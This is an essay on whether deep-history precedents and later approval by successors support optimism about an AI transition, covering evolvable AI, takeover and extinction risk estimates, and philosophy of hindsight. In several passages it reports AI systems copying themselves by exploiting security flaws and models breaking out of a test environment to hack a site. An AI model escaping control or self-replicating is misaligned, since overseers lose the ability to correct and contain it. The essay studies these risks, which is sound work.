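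Newer estimates complicate the idea of a pause. Historians used to estimate yearly incomes by multiplying a day's pay by an assumed number of working days. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf (2019) instead used the pay of men hired by the year and concluded that incomes began to grow about two centuries earlier than most historians had thought. But they attribute much of the growth to people working more days, so higher incomes did not necessarily mean better lives. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney (1998) estimated that life expectancy at birth in large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s.

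The four reference classes compare as follows:

| Class | Number of cases | Fate of incumbents | Verdict of those who came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass extinctions | One to about a dozen | Many dominant groups died out | People are often glad of the one that removed the dinosaurs |
| Major transitions | Eight on the 1995 list | Parts lost independence; many outside groups persisted | People value the results, since they are among them |
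| Meeting a more capable competitor | Many species, but one main competitor | All other humans and most giant plant-eaters died out | Divided; many people regret the losses |
| Human economic transitions | Two main ones, with several origins of farming | Some people displaced; health or wages suffered for decades or longer | Mostly favourable to industry; divided on farming |

In all four classes, someone later benefited, but the incumbents often did badly. The last class is the most encouraging for incumbents because their own descendants eventually gained from industrialisation, though even those gains took decades.

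### How closely the cases resemble AI

Each class resembles AI in only some respects. The speed of change matters. Yeast and bacteria, for example, adapted to changes that were gradual but died when the same changes were sudden. Most major transitions probably took millions of years, and farming took about 2,500 years to spread from Greece to Britain. Power looms largely replaced hand looms in British cotton weaving within about 40 years. Apart from the asteroid, industrialisation is therefore the closest match for a transition that takes a few decades.

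Another difference is whether the newcomer arises by design or by blind selection. Organisms evolve mainly through natural selection acting on random mutations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) notes that later AI systems can also inherit what earlier ones learned, and that AI agents can decide where to concentrate the search for improvements. Change could therefore be much faster and more directed than in biology.

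Whether design gives humans control over AI depends on who does the designing. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers AI systems that write the programs for their own successors. In its model, as long as people control the computers, they can decide which of the proposed successors run, but not which ones are proposed. This gives humans more power over AI than mammoths had over humans, but less than an engineer has over an ordinary machine.

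The number of cases in a class also matters less than how independent they are. Suppose a class has *n* cases and the outcomes of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. The class is then worth as much evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. The 57 giant plant-eaters all faced the same competitor. If the correlation between their fates was 0.5, an invented figure, they amount to only about two independent cases. Major transitions aren't independent either, since animals could not have evolved without complex cells. The origins of farming are a better sample because people began to farm separately in at least ten parts of the world. Skeletons from several of these regions also show worse health after the change, although those from parts of Southeast Asia do not.

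Only the people in economic transitions could foresee what was coming, and some of them tried to stop it. Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines that threatened their livelihoods. Their foresight was of little use because they lacked power. Most workers couldn't vote, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812. Later workers won limits on working hours, legal trade unions and, in many cases, the vote. It is unclear how much these gains contributed to the rise in wages after 1840, because Allen attributes the rise mainly to investment in machines and buildings that made workers more productive.

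Wages could rise during industrialization because factories still needed workers. That may not carry over to AI, because companies are trying to build AI that can do nearly all work. Horses, which also worked in the industrial economy, are a less comforting comparison. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about three million by 1960, because engines could do their work.

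### Is AI a major transition?

Szathmáry, who founded the theory of major transitions with Maynard Smith, does not expect the next one to be benign. In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The paper is about AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution, which they think may soon emerge. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, published by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns of a new major transition in which such AI "will replace or at least dominate humans" if people fail to act.

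Müller and colleagues distinguish two ways in which AI could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In an "ecosystem" scenario, systems copy themselves without human control, and those that spread best become common. They note that even very simple self-copying programs evolve cheating and parasitism in these conditions. A replicator doesn't have to be intelligent to be dangerous, since even the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals.

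Smart takes comfort from the idea that people are domesticating AI, but Müller and colleagues think that breeding could go wrong. Farmers selected animals for traits such as milk and meat production, which didn't make them harder to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that has allowed humans to control other species. Imperfect control also favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

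The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees. He and Simon Friederich argued in *The Selfish Machine* that competition between AI systems need not make them selfish. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry says the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. People currently select AI systems for being helpful and obedient. In July 2026 he published a short reply to Müller and colleagues, "Domesticated, not feral", in the same journal.

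Boudry makes the argument at more length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Müller and colleagues had cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry answers that people choose the tests that determine which of its agents reproduce. He also denies that greater intelligence brings a desire for power, since chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. He compares the many companies and users who select AI for different purposes to the thousands of independent breeders who produced today's dogs.

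Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, say that breeders can judge an increasingly complex AI only by its behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that some AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, in some cases by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution, but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Because the possible harm includes the collapse of society, they want regulation before there is proof.

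In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry points out that dog breeders also judged animals by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years, without understanding their genes. He thinks precaution has often caused harm, for example when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. Readers of the post replied that OpenAI models had recently broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. This weakens the comparison with well-behaved domestic animals, although an escape is not the same as evolution.

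Both sides agree that releasing self-copying AI would be dangerous and that governments should ban it. Boudry even thinks a release will probably happen at some point, by accident or through malice. The two sides disagree about how close it is and how bad it would be.

An experiment by Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, bears on whether human-made incentives keep AI useful. They created populations of 20 AI agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different standing instructions. Each agent earned money by answering arithmetic problems. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions. Nobody told the agents about the payments or gave them feedback, so they could not plan around the incentives.

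In one market, agents paid a fine for wrong answers. In the other, they paid for each token, a small chunk of text that a model writes, but wrong answers cost nothing. These are the averages over ten runs of each condition:

| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens per answer in round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 160 |
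| Random removal, no payments | 38% | 67% | 383 |

The charge per token favoured instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". Agents that wrote less also reasoned less and made more mistakes, so selecting for low token use reduced accuracy. This supports Müller and colleagues' worry that selecting for one trait can change another that matters for control.

But the study by Pilgrim and colleagues is not evidence that AI will become selfish or escape. Its market didn't reward correct answers at all, whereas most customers would notice a calculator that was wrong 90% of the time. The danger is greater for qualities customers can't easily check. The study used one model and one kind of task, and did not test a market that priced both accuracy and tokens.

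Boudry also draws reassurance from deep history, arguing that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, predators rarely eat all their prey, and arms races rarely end in permanent victory. These patterns are subject to survivorship bias, because a parasite that kills off its only host dies out too, so we don't see it today. There are also serious exceptions, such as the fungal disease that Ben Scheele and colleagues (2019) linked to declines in at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of which are presumed extinct. The fungus can infect many kinds of amphibian, so it can persist after one host species dies out.

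### A joint human and AI individual

Müller and colleagues mostly consider AI as a rival to people, but a major transition could also join the two. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that growing dependence could eventually make humans and AI a single unit on which natural selection acts. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes one possible arrangement, in which humans supply reproduction and energy while AI handles information.

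Hochberg says that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. This is close to saying that major transitions turn out benign, but the stability belongs to the whole organisation, not to parts such as mitochondria.

Rainey's later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, gives transmissible cancers as an unpleasant precedent for a newcomer that arises from within. These cancers, which include a tumour in dogs and a facial cancer in Tasmanian devils, each began as cells in one animal's body and now spread from animal to animal as independent lineages. AI therefore won't necessarily share human interests just because humans make it, although people have far more influence over its development than a dog has over its tumours.

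Whether AI already counts as a major transition depends partly on the definition. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey distinguishes a broad category, changes in how information is stored and passed on, from a narrower one, changes that also create a new unit of selection. AI may fit the broad category, but today's systems don't obviously fit the narrower one. Rainey describes large language models as persistent systems that developers retrain and update and that don't reproduce independently.

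Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) is similarly cautious. It says that AI systems are becoming more complex and working in teams, which resembles major transitions, but that such trends also occur in ordinary evolution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that the distinction between breeding and uncontrolled evolution will be hard to use in regulation until somebody defines measurable thresholds for it.

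Whether AI counts as a major transition matters less to the argument from deep history than it might seem. The precedents include a loss of independence for the parts, so being a major transition would not in itself be good news for humans. If AI is not one, optimists can't use those precedents at all.

### Turning past cases into numbers

Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade. It finds 11 since 1500, or about 2% per year. Among events of at least that size, probability is roughly inversely proportional to the death toll. Events that kill 10% of people therefore have a probability of about 0.2% per year, or 5% over 25 years. All 11 were epidemics, wars or famines, and no new technology directly caused any of them.

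Steinhardt compares AI with the causes of past disasters. Many of these causes could copy themselves, like germs, or coordinate to take resources, like armies. AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly and learn to coordinate, and they may seek power. Steinhardt treats this as a reason for concern but does not convert it into a probability. A forecaster who compared AI only with other new technologies might instead feel reassured.

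Steinhardt also examines extinctions of other species, which typically occur at a rate of about one per species per million years, or roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per century for a single species. This average doesn't show what makes extinction likely. A predator usually can't wipe out its prey, because prey evolve defences and the predator starves when prey become scarce. Extinction is more likely when a newcomer meets unprepared prey and has other sources of food. AI currently needs people to supply its chips and electricity, which gives humans some protection. By Steinhardt's reasoning, that protection would weaken if AI could maintain itself without people.

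He writes that about 34% of all mammals died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, which is almost certainly wrong. There are more than 6,000 living species of mammals, so the 161 known extinctions amount to less than 3%. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* gives almost the same figure for large and medium-sized mammals only, which is much more plausible.

Freitas-Groff goes further than Steinhardt and produces estimates for AI itself. He collects several reference classes and calculates from each the chance that AI more capable than humans would cause human extinction within 50 years. He then averages the estimates in each class, giving more weight to those he finds more credible:

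| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Incidents involving current AI | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | 0.06% |

High values can dominate the arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average. His geometric mean averages the odds by multiplication, which gives very low values more influence. Across all the classes, the arithmetic mean is about 4% and the geometric mean about 0.03%, so the choice of average alone changes the answer more than a hundredfold. He considers starting points from one in 10,000 to one in six reasonable for the risk of extinction by 2070.

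The definition of each class matters just as much, because it can change the extinction rate even when the fossil evidence stays the same. Freitas-Groff starts from the estimate that half of large mammal species died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant newcomer, the rate is 50%. But other great apes are also intelligent, and as far as he knows none has caused an extinction. Counting all eight great ape species lowers the rate to 6.25%, and counting all of the about 450 primate species lowers it to 0.11%.

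The estimates from inventions have a similar weakness. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff begins with a standard assumption about unknown probabilities and updates it for each invention that turned out harmless. After *n* of them, the estimated chance for the next is

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

Counting seven past inventions gives a risk of about 6%, and counting 80 gives about 0.6%. Someone who counts guns, bombs and missiles separately will therefore get a lower risk than someone who counts all weapons as one invention. The record is also subject to an observation selection effect.

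Besides extinction, he estimates the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control. His range is 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% and 26%. In these classes, incumbents are much more likely to lose control of resources than to die out, and the parts in major transitions fared similarly.

Freitas-Groff recognises that people can just trade their favourite comparisons, which is known as "reference-class tennis". He answers that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone has to rely on to get a high or low estimate. His highest estimates of extinction risk depend on the comparison with humans' effect on other animals. He sensibly offers all his numbers as starting points for people to adjust.

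### Pessimistic comparisons

The objections to the argument from deep history apply equally to these pessimistic comparisons. The fate of the mammoths comes from the only clear case of a species becoming far more capable than all others. Greater intelligence alone also does not always bring dominance. In a note, Freitas-Groff repeats the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's point that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

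Pessimists, like optimists, can choose dramatic cases. Freitas-Groff cites data from islands suggesting that each introduced species of mammal predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by only about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters had no measurable effect. A list of famous invasions would give a far worse impression. Effects vary widely around these averages, however, and a single kind of predator can still be devastating on an island where birds have no defences.

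The mechanisms also differ. Humans killed large mammals for food and cleared their habitats, whereas AI doesn't need people for food. Freitas-Groff replies that hunting is one example of a more general problem, in which a newcomer uses resources without regard for its neighbours. This makes the comparison more relevant but less precise, because the risk then depends on what goals AI systems will have and what limits people can put on them. Mammoths couldn't train humans, inspect them or switch them off. Boudry adds that an AI acting on its own would have to compete with other AI systems under human control.

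Horses are an imperfect model for similar reasons. Unlike people, they could not own shares in the companies that made tractors, vote for a pension or refuse to buy a car. The Luddites' experience suggests, though, that people who lack such powers do not benefit when others have them.

A single past case can show that an outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. The mammoths show that a more capable newcomer can destroy incumbents without hating them, and the mammals after the asteroid show that a catastrophe can lead to something people value. Neither case gives a probability for AI. The optimist's premise 6 is that the AI transition will *probably* turn out well, so it needs more support than a favourable precedent. A pessimist who says that AI will probably wipe out humanity needs more evidence than the mammoth case, but one who says only that the danger is worth preventing can rely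 on much weaker evidence.

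## Whether later approval can justify an upheaval

People's later gladness about a choice can be entirely reasonable without giving anyone a reason to make that choice. So even if we knew for certain that whoever exists after the AI transition will be glad it happened, that might not be a reason to welcome it. Smart, who expects people in ten years to look back approvingly on 2026, would probably count it as one, and people often make their own decisions this way.

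### Being glad afterwards

Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) begins with an evening when she was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a movie. She realised she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, whether or not that brings a happy feeling.

The same reasoning seems to go wrong in two of Harman's other cases. In one, parents must decide whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that would allow him to hear. If they don't, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult whose deafness has shaped his character and friendships. They will love him as he is and be glad they decided against the implant. In the other, a 14-year-old girl is thinking about having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and won't wish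 she had waited. Harman thinks that the parents should choose the implant and the girl should wait. Many deaf people would disagree with her about the implant, but few people would disagree with her about the girl.

The young mother can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited and still rationally prefer the world that has her child in it, so her later gladness need not be a mistake. Harman sets aside cases where later gladness is a mistake, like the contentment of someone on a drug that makes bad choices feel good.

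Harman suggests that the reasoning relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and don't expect to know less or judge worse by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs. If you know that tomorrow you will have good grounds to think a bridge is unsafe, you should think so today, because your future self is in effect an expert.

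Harman argues that Reflection for Desires is false because preferences differ from beliefs. Beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about the bridge is the same on both days. But what it is reasonable to prefer can depend on whom you love, which changes over time. The girl doesn't yet love the child she might have, so she lacks the reason her older self would have.

The reasoning about the paper still works, because finishing the paper really is the better choice, and that is also why she will be glad. Her gladness is a sign that the choice is good, and doesn't make it good. Harman lists four things that make the sign unreliable:

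- The gladness will be unreasonable.
- It will rest on misleading evidence.
- It will come from love for someone.
- It will come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

The last two would probably apply to successors after an AI transition. If these successors have attachments at all, they will be attached to each other and to their way of life, and will find it hard to identify with whoever would have existed instead.

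### Two futures that both approve

If the girl waits, she will have a different child in her twenties, whom Harman calls Tommy, and will be glad she waited. So the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it" supports both having a baby now and waiting.

A 14-year-old girl can't settle whether she should have a baby by asking which choice would make her *more* glad. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is only just managing. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off. Mary would be intensely glad if she had the child, because she would love it, but only mildly glad if she didn't, because people rarely feel strongly about having been prudent. The girl would be glad either way, but that doesn't make both choices reasonable, and it would still be unreasonable for her to have a baby at 14.

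In one possible AI transition, companies build AI as fast as they can, humans lose control and die out, and digital successors spread through the solar system. In another, people build AI slowly and stay in charge, and their descendants live alongside it. The inhabitants of each future could love one another and be glad that history produced them. If both groups would be glad, their gladness gives us no reason to choose one future over the other. How glad they would be doesn't help us choose either, especially if the digital successors' designers made them enthusiastic.

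Harman notes one way to resist this. On some theories of well-being, satisfying a desire is good in itself, so the successors' gladness would count directly in favour of their future. But anyone who reasons this way has to count every satisfied or frustrated desire in both futures, including the desires of the people who die in the first.

### The non-identity problem

Successors might go further and say that the transition was good *for them*. The non-identity problem makes this hard to use as a justification. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so conceiving even slightly earlier or later leads to a different child. In 1983 the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a girl who has a baby too young. If she had waited, that child would never have existed, so her decision was worse for him only if his life is worse than no life at all. Many people still think she should have waited,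 because a child born later would have had a better start.

Parfit makes the same point about whole populations. A country can choose a risky energy policy that raises living standards slightly for the next two centuries but causes a catastrophe later. The policy affects which people meet and when they have children. After enough time, nobody alive would have existed under the safer policy. If the catastrophe's victims had lives worth living, they can't say the risky policy left them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* stresses that the difficulty extends far beyond decisions about having children.

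Successors who owe their existence to the AI transition would be in the same position. Even a reckless transition that gave them barely tolerable lives would not have made them worse off, so their lack of complaint would not excuse the people who caused it. Incumbents, the people alive today, exist whichever way the transition goes, so it can make them better or worse off in the ordinary sense.

### Wishing history had gone differently

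In *History and Persons* (2019), Guy Kahane applies the non-identity problem to the past. If the First World War had not happened, different couples would have met, and many or most people now alive would not exist. Someone who is glad to be alive and also wishes the war had never happened seems to want two incompatible things.

Kahane's solution is to make the gladness conditional. Given that the war happened, people can be glad that a further series of accidents led to their birth, while still wishing the war had not happened. He thinks it would be monstrous to accept the horrors of history for the sake of our existence. The same distinction applies to the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. People can be glad that, given that it hit, mammals flourished and humans evolved. This doesn't amount to approving of the impact, so it doesn't support welcoming upheavals in general.

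Kahane then distinguishes two ways of ranking possible histories. An impersonal ranking adds up the well-being in each, regardless of who exists. A person-centred ranking compares histories by how well they would have gone for the people who actually lived.

On the impersonal ranking, a history without the First World War may be better than ours, but one without the Black Death is better still if it also avoids later disasters of the same size. Each better history departs from ours at an earlier point. Kahane extends this reasoning to before human history began, imagining that an asteroid narrowly misses the Earth and a less selfish, less aggressive intelligent species evolves instead of ours. Anyone who defends the cosmic version of the argument from deep history must therefore accept that the arrival of humans may have been a loss.

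Kahane objects that this ranking ignores the people we feel sorry for. In a history without the Black Death, almost none of the victims of the Holocaust would have been born, so that history is no better for them. Kahane argues that when people wish the Holocaust had not happened, they mostly wish it for the victims' sake.

But the simplest person-centred ranking, which adds up the well-being of everyone who has actually lived, also has an ugly result. Most of the seven billion or so people alive when Kahane was writing would not have existed without the Second World War, and most of their lives are worth living, so their well-being could outweigh the suffering of the war's victims. Any upheaval would likewise rank well if enough happy beings existed afterwards because of it. Kahane avoids this by giving much more weight to the suffering of the worst off than to later good that depends on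 it. He also keeps one impersonal element, a reason not to wish miserable people into existence, so that his view doesn't ignore the distant future.

Saul Smilansky (2020), in *The Moral Evaluation of Past Tragedies*, presents the conflict as a puzzle. A history in which the victims of slavery, the First World War and the Holocaust lived free and peaceful lives seems morally better, yet he finds that neither a personal nor an impersonal evaluation supports that conclusion. Kahane's examples suggest that this is because a personal evaluation has to include the huge number of later people who owe their existence to the tragedies, while an impersonal one gives no weight to whether it is the victims or other people who live well. Kahane tries to escape the puzzle with his mixed view, but he admits that it is only a sketch.

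Kahane is writing about attitudes to the past, so he offers no rule for decisions about the future, but his central claim is relevant to them. He holds that people who actually exist matter for their own sake in a way that merely possible people don't. Once the successors in an AI transition existed, they could reasonably prefer the history that contains them, but before the transition they are merely possible, and the actual people are those alive now.

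### Loving the result and approving of the cause

In *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), a summary of his 2013 book, R. Jay Wallace goes further than Kahane. He argues that people who love someone or build their lives around a project can't keep their gladness conditional. Love commits them to affirming whatever was necessary for the loved one to exist, so a young mother who loves her child is committed to affirming her decision to conceive. Wallace calls this spread of approval into the past the "affirmation dynamic". It extends to events nobody in the family chose, and may commit people to affirming atrocities without which their loved ones would never have been born. He calls this conclusion a modest form of nihilism.

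Wallace doesn't think that affirming a decision makes it right. One of his main examples comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, abandoning his family and then producing great art in Tahiti. Williams thought that success could justify the painter's decision after the fact, at least for the painter himself, but Wallace disagrees. In the London Review of Books' *The View from Here*, Thomas Nagel explains the point with the example of a friend who breaks a promise to drive you to the airport. You miss your flight, which crashes and kills everyone on board. You can't regret the broken promise, but your friend should still have kept it.

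Nagel also thinks the affirmation has to stop somewhere. He proposes a "statute of limitations", under which people can take much of the past as given and approve or regret only what came later.

Oded Na'aman (2017), in *Can We Intend the Past?*, argues that the affirmation dynamic never begins, because you can intend only what you think you might do, and nobody thinks they can bring about the past. Wallace treats affirming something as similar to intending it, as if you would bring it about again if you could. Niko Kolodny defended the dynamic on that basis, since anyone who intends a goal is committed to the necessary means. Na'aman replies that adding "if I could" doesn't help, because you could also "intend" to run naked down the street if 2 + 2 = 5, and that commits you to nothing.

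On Na'aman's account, regret is more like a wish, and a wish needn't involve choosing between complete histories. Someone who gets food poisoning from a burger can wish they hadn't eaten it without wishing they had eaten any other meal in particular. In the same way, Na'aman can wish that the Holocaust had not happened without preferring a history in which the people he loves don't exist.

Neither view helps the argument from deep history. If Wallace is right, successors who love one another would be committed to affirming the upheaval that produced them, however terrible it was, so their affirmation would be no evidence that it was good. If Na'aman is right, they could love their lives and still wish the upheaval had never happened, so being glad to exist would not amount to approving of it. Smilansky adds that people who wish some other group had never been born are making a self-defeating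 wish, because they would almost certainly not exist in a history without that group. Successors would face the same problem if they wished away the transition, which is one more reason to expect few regrets from them.

### Choosing for people who will be changed

Harman's cases are mostly about a person's own later attitude. AI developers are making choices that affect everyone else and may change what other people value. Dana Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015) examines this kind of choice through the case of parents, who often tell children "you'll be glad I did it".

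One of Howard's examples is an old clown from the Fratellini family, who said on television that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and who blessed his father for it. Even if the father could have predicted this, she argues, the prediction would not have justified breaking the boy's legs. The injury took away most of the other lives the boy might have led. People left with few options sometimes adjust their preferences to fit them without noticing, and philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. The father couldn't have known whether his son's gladness would be real approval or a way of coping.

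John Rawls raised a more general worry with the case of a psychiatrist who uses shock therapy to change a patient's philosophical beliefs. The patient may later endorse the treatment, but only because it changed those beliefs. Howard thinks Rawls dismisses such approval too quickly, because everyone's values have causes. A child who hates piano lessons may grow up to love music and be able to explain why it is worth the effort. Howard cares less about whether the choice caused the new values than about whether the person can give independent reasons for them.

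Her proposal is to compare the attitudes that would follow from each option:

| Choice | Attitude if it happens | Attitude if it doesn't | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harman works on her paper | Glad | Regret | She should work |
| The father breaks his son's legs | Glad, perhaps only as a way of coping | Reasonably glad | He should not do it |
| The parents choose the implant | Glad | Glad | Undecided |
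| Milo goes to school | Regret | Regret | Undecided |

Milo, the boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth*, wants to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. Howard says that in the undecided cases, people have to look for other reasons. She doesn't conclude that both options are equally good.

The comparison gives some support to optimists about AI. Suppose a woman has a disease that only advanced AI could cure in time. If AI progress is fast, she lives and is glad of it. If it is slow, she may reasonably regret the delay until she dies. Howard's method favours speed in her case because it counts the attitudes of someone who exists in both futures. But the method depends on predicting what will happen. If fast progress might also kill her, we can't assume that she will survive to be glad of it.

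The comparison with parents also has a limit. Howard chose parents partly to set aside the question of whether someone has the authority to decide for another person. Parents have to decide for babies, who can't yet decide for themselves. AI companies have no such authority over adults, who can say now whether they accept the risk.

### When hindsight deserves weight

The best defence of hindsight is that later judges may be better judges. They will know how the transition turned out, and they may have corrected moral errors that people make today. In 1750 many Europeans accepted slavery, and their descendants were right to condemn it. If our values contain errors that serious, dismissing later judgments could preserve them.

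Later judges may also know in more detail what is good about their world. In *Retrospection*, Setiya (2016) argues that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the particular facts that give us reasons than to the mere fact that such reasons exist. Before a transition, people might know only that the new world will contain something worthwhile. Its inhabitants would know the particular friendships, discoveries and works of art, and could reasonably care about them more.

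Assessing this defence requires separating new information from new values, as Bernhard Salow does in *Partiality and Retrospective Justification*. In one of his cases, Gauguin takes his family's life savings to Las Vegas, bets everything on a single number at roulette and wins. He is glad he did it, but the thought of the risk rightly makes him feel sick. Learning that a gamble succeeded doesn't show that it was reasonable. An AI company that took a large risk of killing everyone would not have acted well just because everyone survived.

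Salow thinks new values can matter more. He describes a couple who must choose between adopting Alfred, who will have a reasonable life either way, and Bob, who badly needs a family. They choose Alfred because he has a cute smile. That is the wrong decision, but they come to love Alfred, and from then on his welfare rightly has special weight for them. Salow argues that they should not feel remorse and, more tentatively, that other people should not blame them. A later change in attachments can perhaps justify no more than this, and the decision was still wrong when they made it.

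The change of mind about slavery was different, because it didn't depend on people growing attached to a world without slavery. Critics could give reasons that already applied in 1750, and enslaved people didn't need hindsight to understand them. If future judges have better values in this sense, their reasons could in principle persuade people today.

Later approval is evidence that a transition was good only if people would be less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose judges would approve of 90% of good transitions but only 30% of bad ones. Their approval would then triple the odds that a transition was good. If they would approve of 90% of both, their approval wouldn't change the odds. Modern approval of the Industrial Revolution is some evidence that it was good, because people can check it against records of wages and life expectancy, and those records might have looked much worse.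 But it doesn't show that Parliament treated the Luddites fairly.

Before a transition, people can only predict whether those who live after it will be glad it happened. If they predict gladness because of evidence that AI will cure diseases and end poverty, those benefits are the reason to go ahead, and the expected gladness adds little. A prediction based only on the tendency to love whatever world one lives in isn't evidence that the world will be good.

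An upheaval can also determine who judges it, much as people can only study past catastrophes that allowed observers to exist afterwards. Suppose an upheaval kills 60 of 100 people, and 30 of the 40 survivors approve of it. The approval rate is 75%, although only 30% of the original population survived and approve. If the survivors then create 900 new beings who all approve, the rate rises to about 99% without any improvement for the original 100.

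AI makes this problem worse than it was in any earlier transition, because developers can shape the values of the systems they build, including whether those systems approve of how they came to exist. Approval produced this way would be like that of Rawls's patient, unless the systems could give reasons for it that also made sense to people who had not gone through the same training.

The most trustworthy judges of a transition would be people who had lived through it and remembered life before it, including those who lost by it. If the incumbents died out, there would be no such judges.

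## Whose good is being measured

Even people who had lived through a transition and remembered life before it would need a standard to judge it by. "It turned out well" is incomplete in the same way as "it is far away". Until someone says who or what did well, and compared with what, the sentence is neither true nor false. People judge the end-Cretaceous extinction by at least five standards, often without saying which they are using:

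| Standard | Evidence needed | Does it exist? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animals alive at the time | Which of them could feel, how they died, what they lost | Only in outline | Bad, unless most of their lives were not worth living |
| The species that vanished | A count of losses, and a reason to think species matter in themselves | The count exists, but philosophers dispute the reason | Bad |
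| The total welfare of all later animals | Numbers and average welfare, both in our world and in one without the impact | No | Unknown |
| Humans now | That people owe their existence to the impact and have good lives | Mostly | Good, if coming into existence can be a benefit |
| Complexity or intelligence for its own sake | Fossil brains, and a forecast of what dinosaurs would have become | The fossils exist, but not the forecast | Unclear |

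Optimists usually judge the asteroid by what it did for humans, who came long afterwards. In an AI transition, the equivalent beneficiaries would be humanity's successors, so the standard that makes the asteroid look best would leave out the effects on humans themselves.

### The asteroid by each standard

Nearly every animal alive at the impact would have died within a few decades anyway. The harm to them was the time they lost and the way they died, probably in many cases from cold or hunger. Fossils can't show what those deaths felt like. In *Was Evolution Worth It?*, Kahane argues that if most animals' lives were worth living, the victims would have been dramatically better off without the extinction. If most were not, he is unsure that the extinction made most of the victims worse off.

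The animals that survived the impact may have suffered too. *Changes in conditions are a priori bad for average animal welfare* argues that a changed environment is more likely to lower animals' welfare than to raise it, because they evolved to fit the old one. This is only a weak presumption, and some survivors gained from having fewer competitors.

The evidence about species is much better, because palaeontologists can estimate how many disappeared. But a species can't feel anything, and counting its extinction as a loss beyond the harm to its members requires a claim about value that can't be established from fossils. In *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes*, Horta (2010) argues that the views of environmentalists who find value in ecosystems, biodiversity or life as such wrongly disregard the suffering of individual animals.

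The extinction of the dinosaurs looks good for humans, because dinosaurs would probably have kept mammals small. But people would not have been worse off without the impact, since they would never have existed (the non-identity problem). Anyone who still says that people benefited by coming into existence has to explain why the descendants the dinosaurs never had did not lose by never existing.

Intelligence did not rise immediately after the impact. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues (2022) scanned the skulls of early mammals and found that their bodies grew faster than their brains for about the first ten million years, and that larger brains for their body size came later. Nobody knows what the dinosaurs would have become in the same 66 million years, but crows and parrots, which descend from dinosaurs, are among the most intelligent animals alive.

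### Does suffering outweigh enjoyment in the wild?

Adding up the welfare of all later animals would require knowing whether a typical wild animal experiences more enjoyment or more suffering. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a science of "welfare biology" to study such questions, and argued that suffering outweighs enjoyment. Most species produce far more young than can survive, so a typical animal dies soon after birth, probably painfully.

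Horta supports this view with the example of Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine. He supposes that a million adults each lay two million eggs and that almost none of the young survive. He also assumes that one egg in ten becomes a young fish, that there is a one in ten chance that these fish can feel, and that each suffers for ten seconds before it dies. Every round of breeding would then involve 200 billion seconds of expected suffering, or about 6,300 years. Only females lay eggs, so the figure should be about half that, given his other assumptions.

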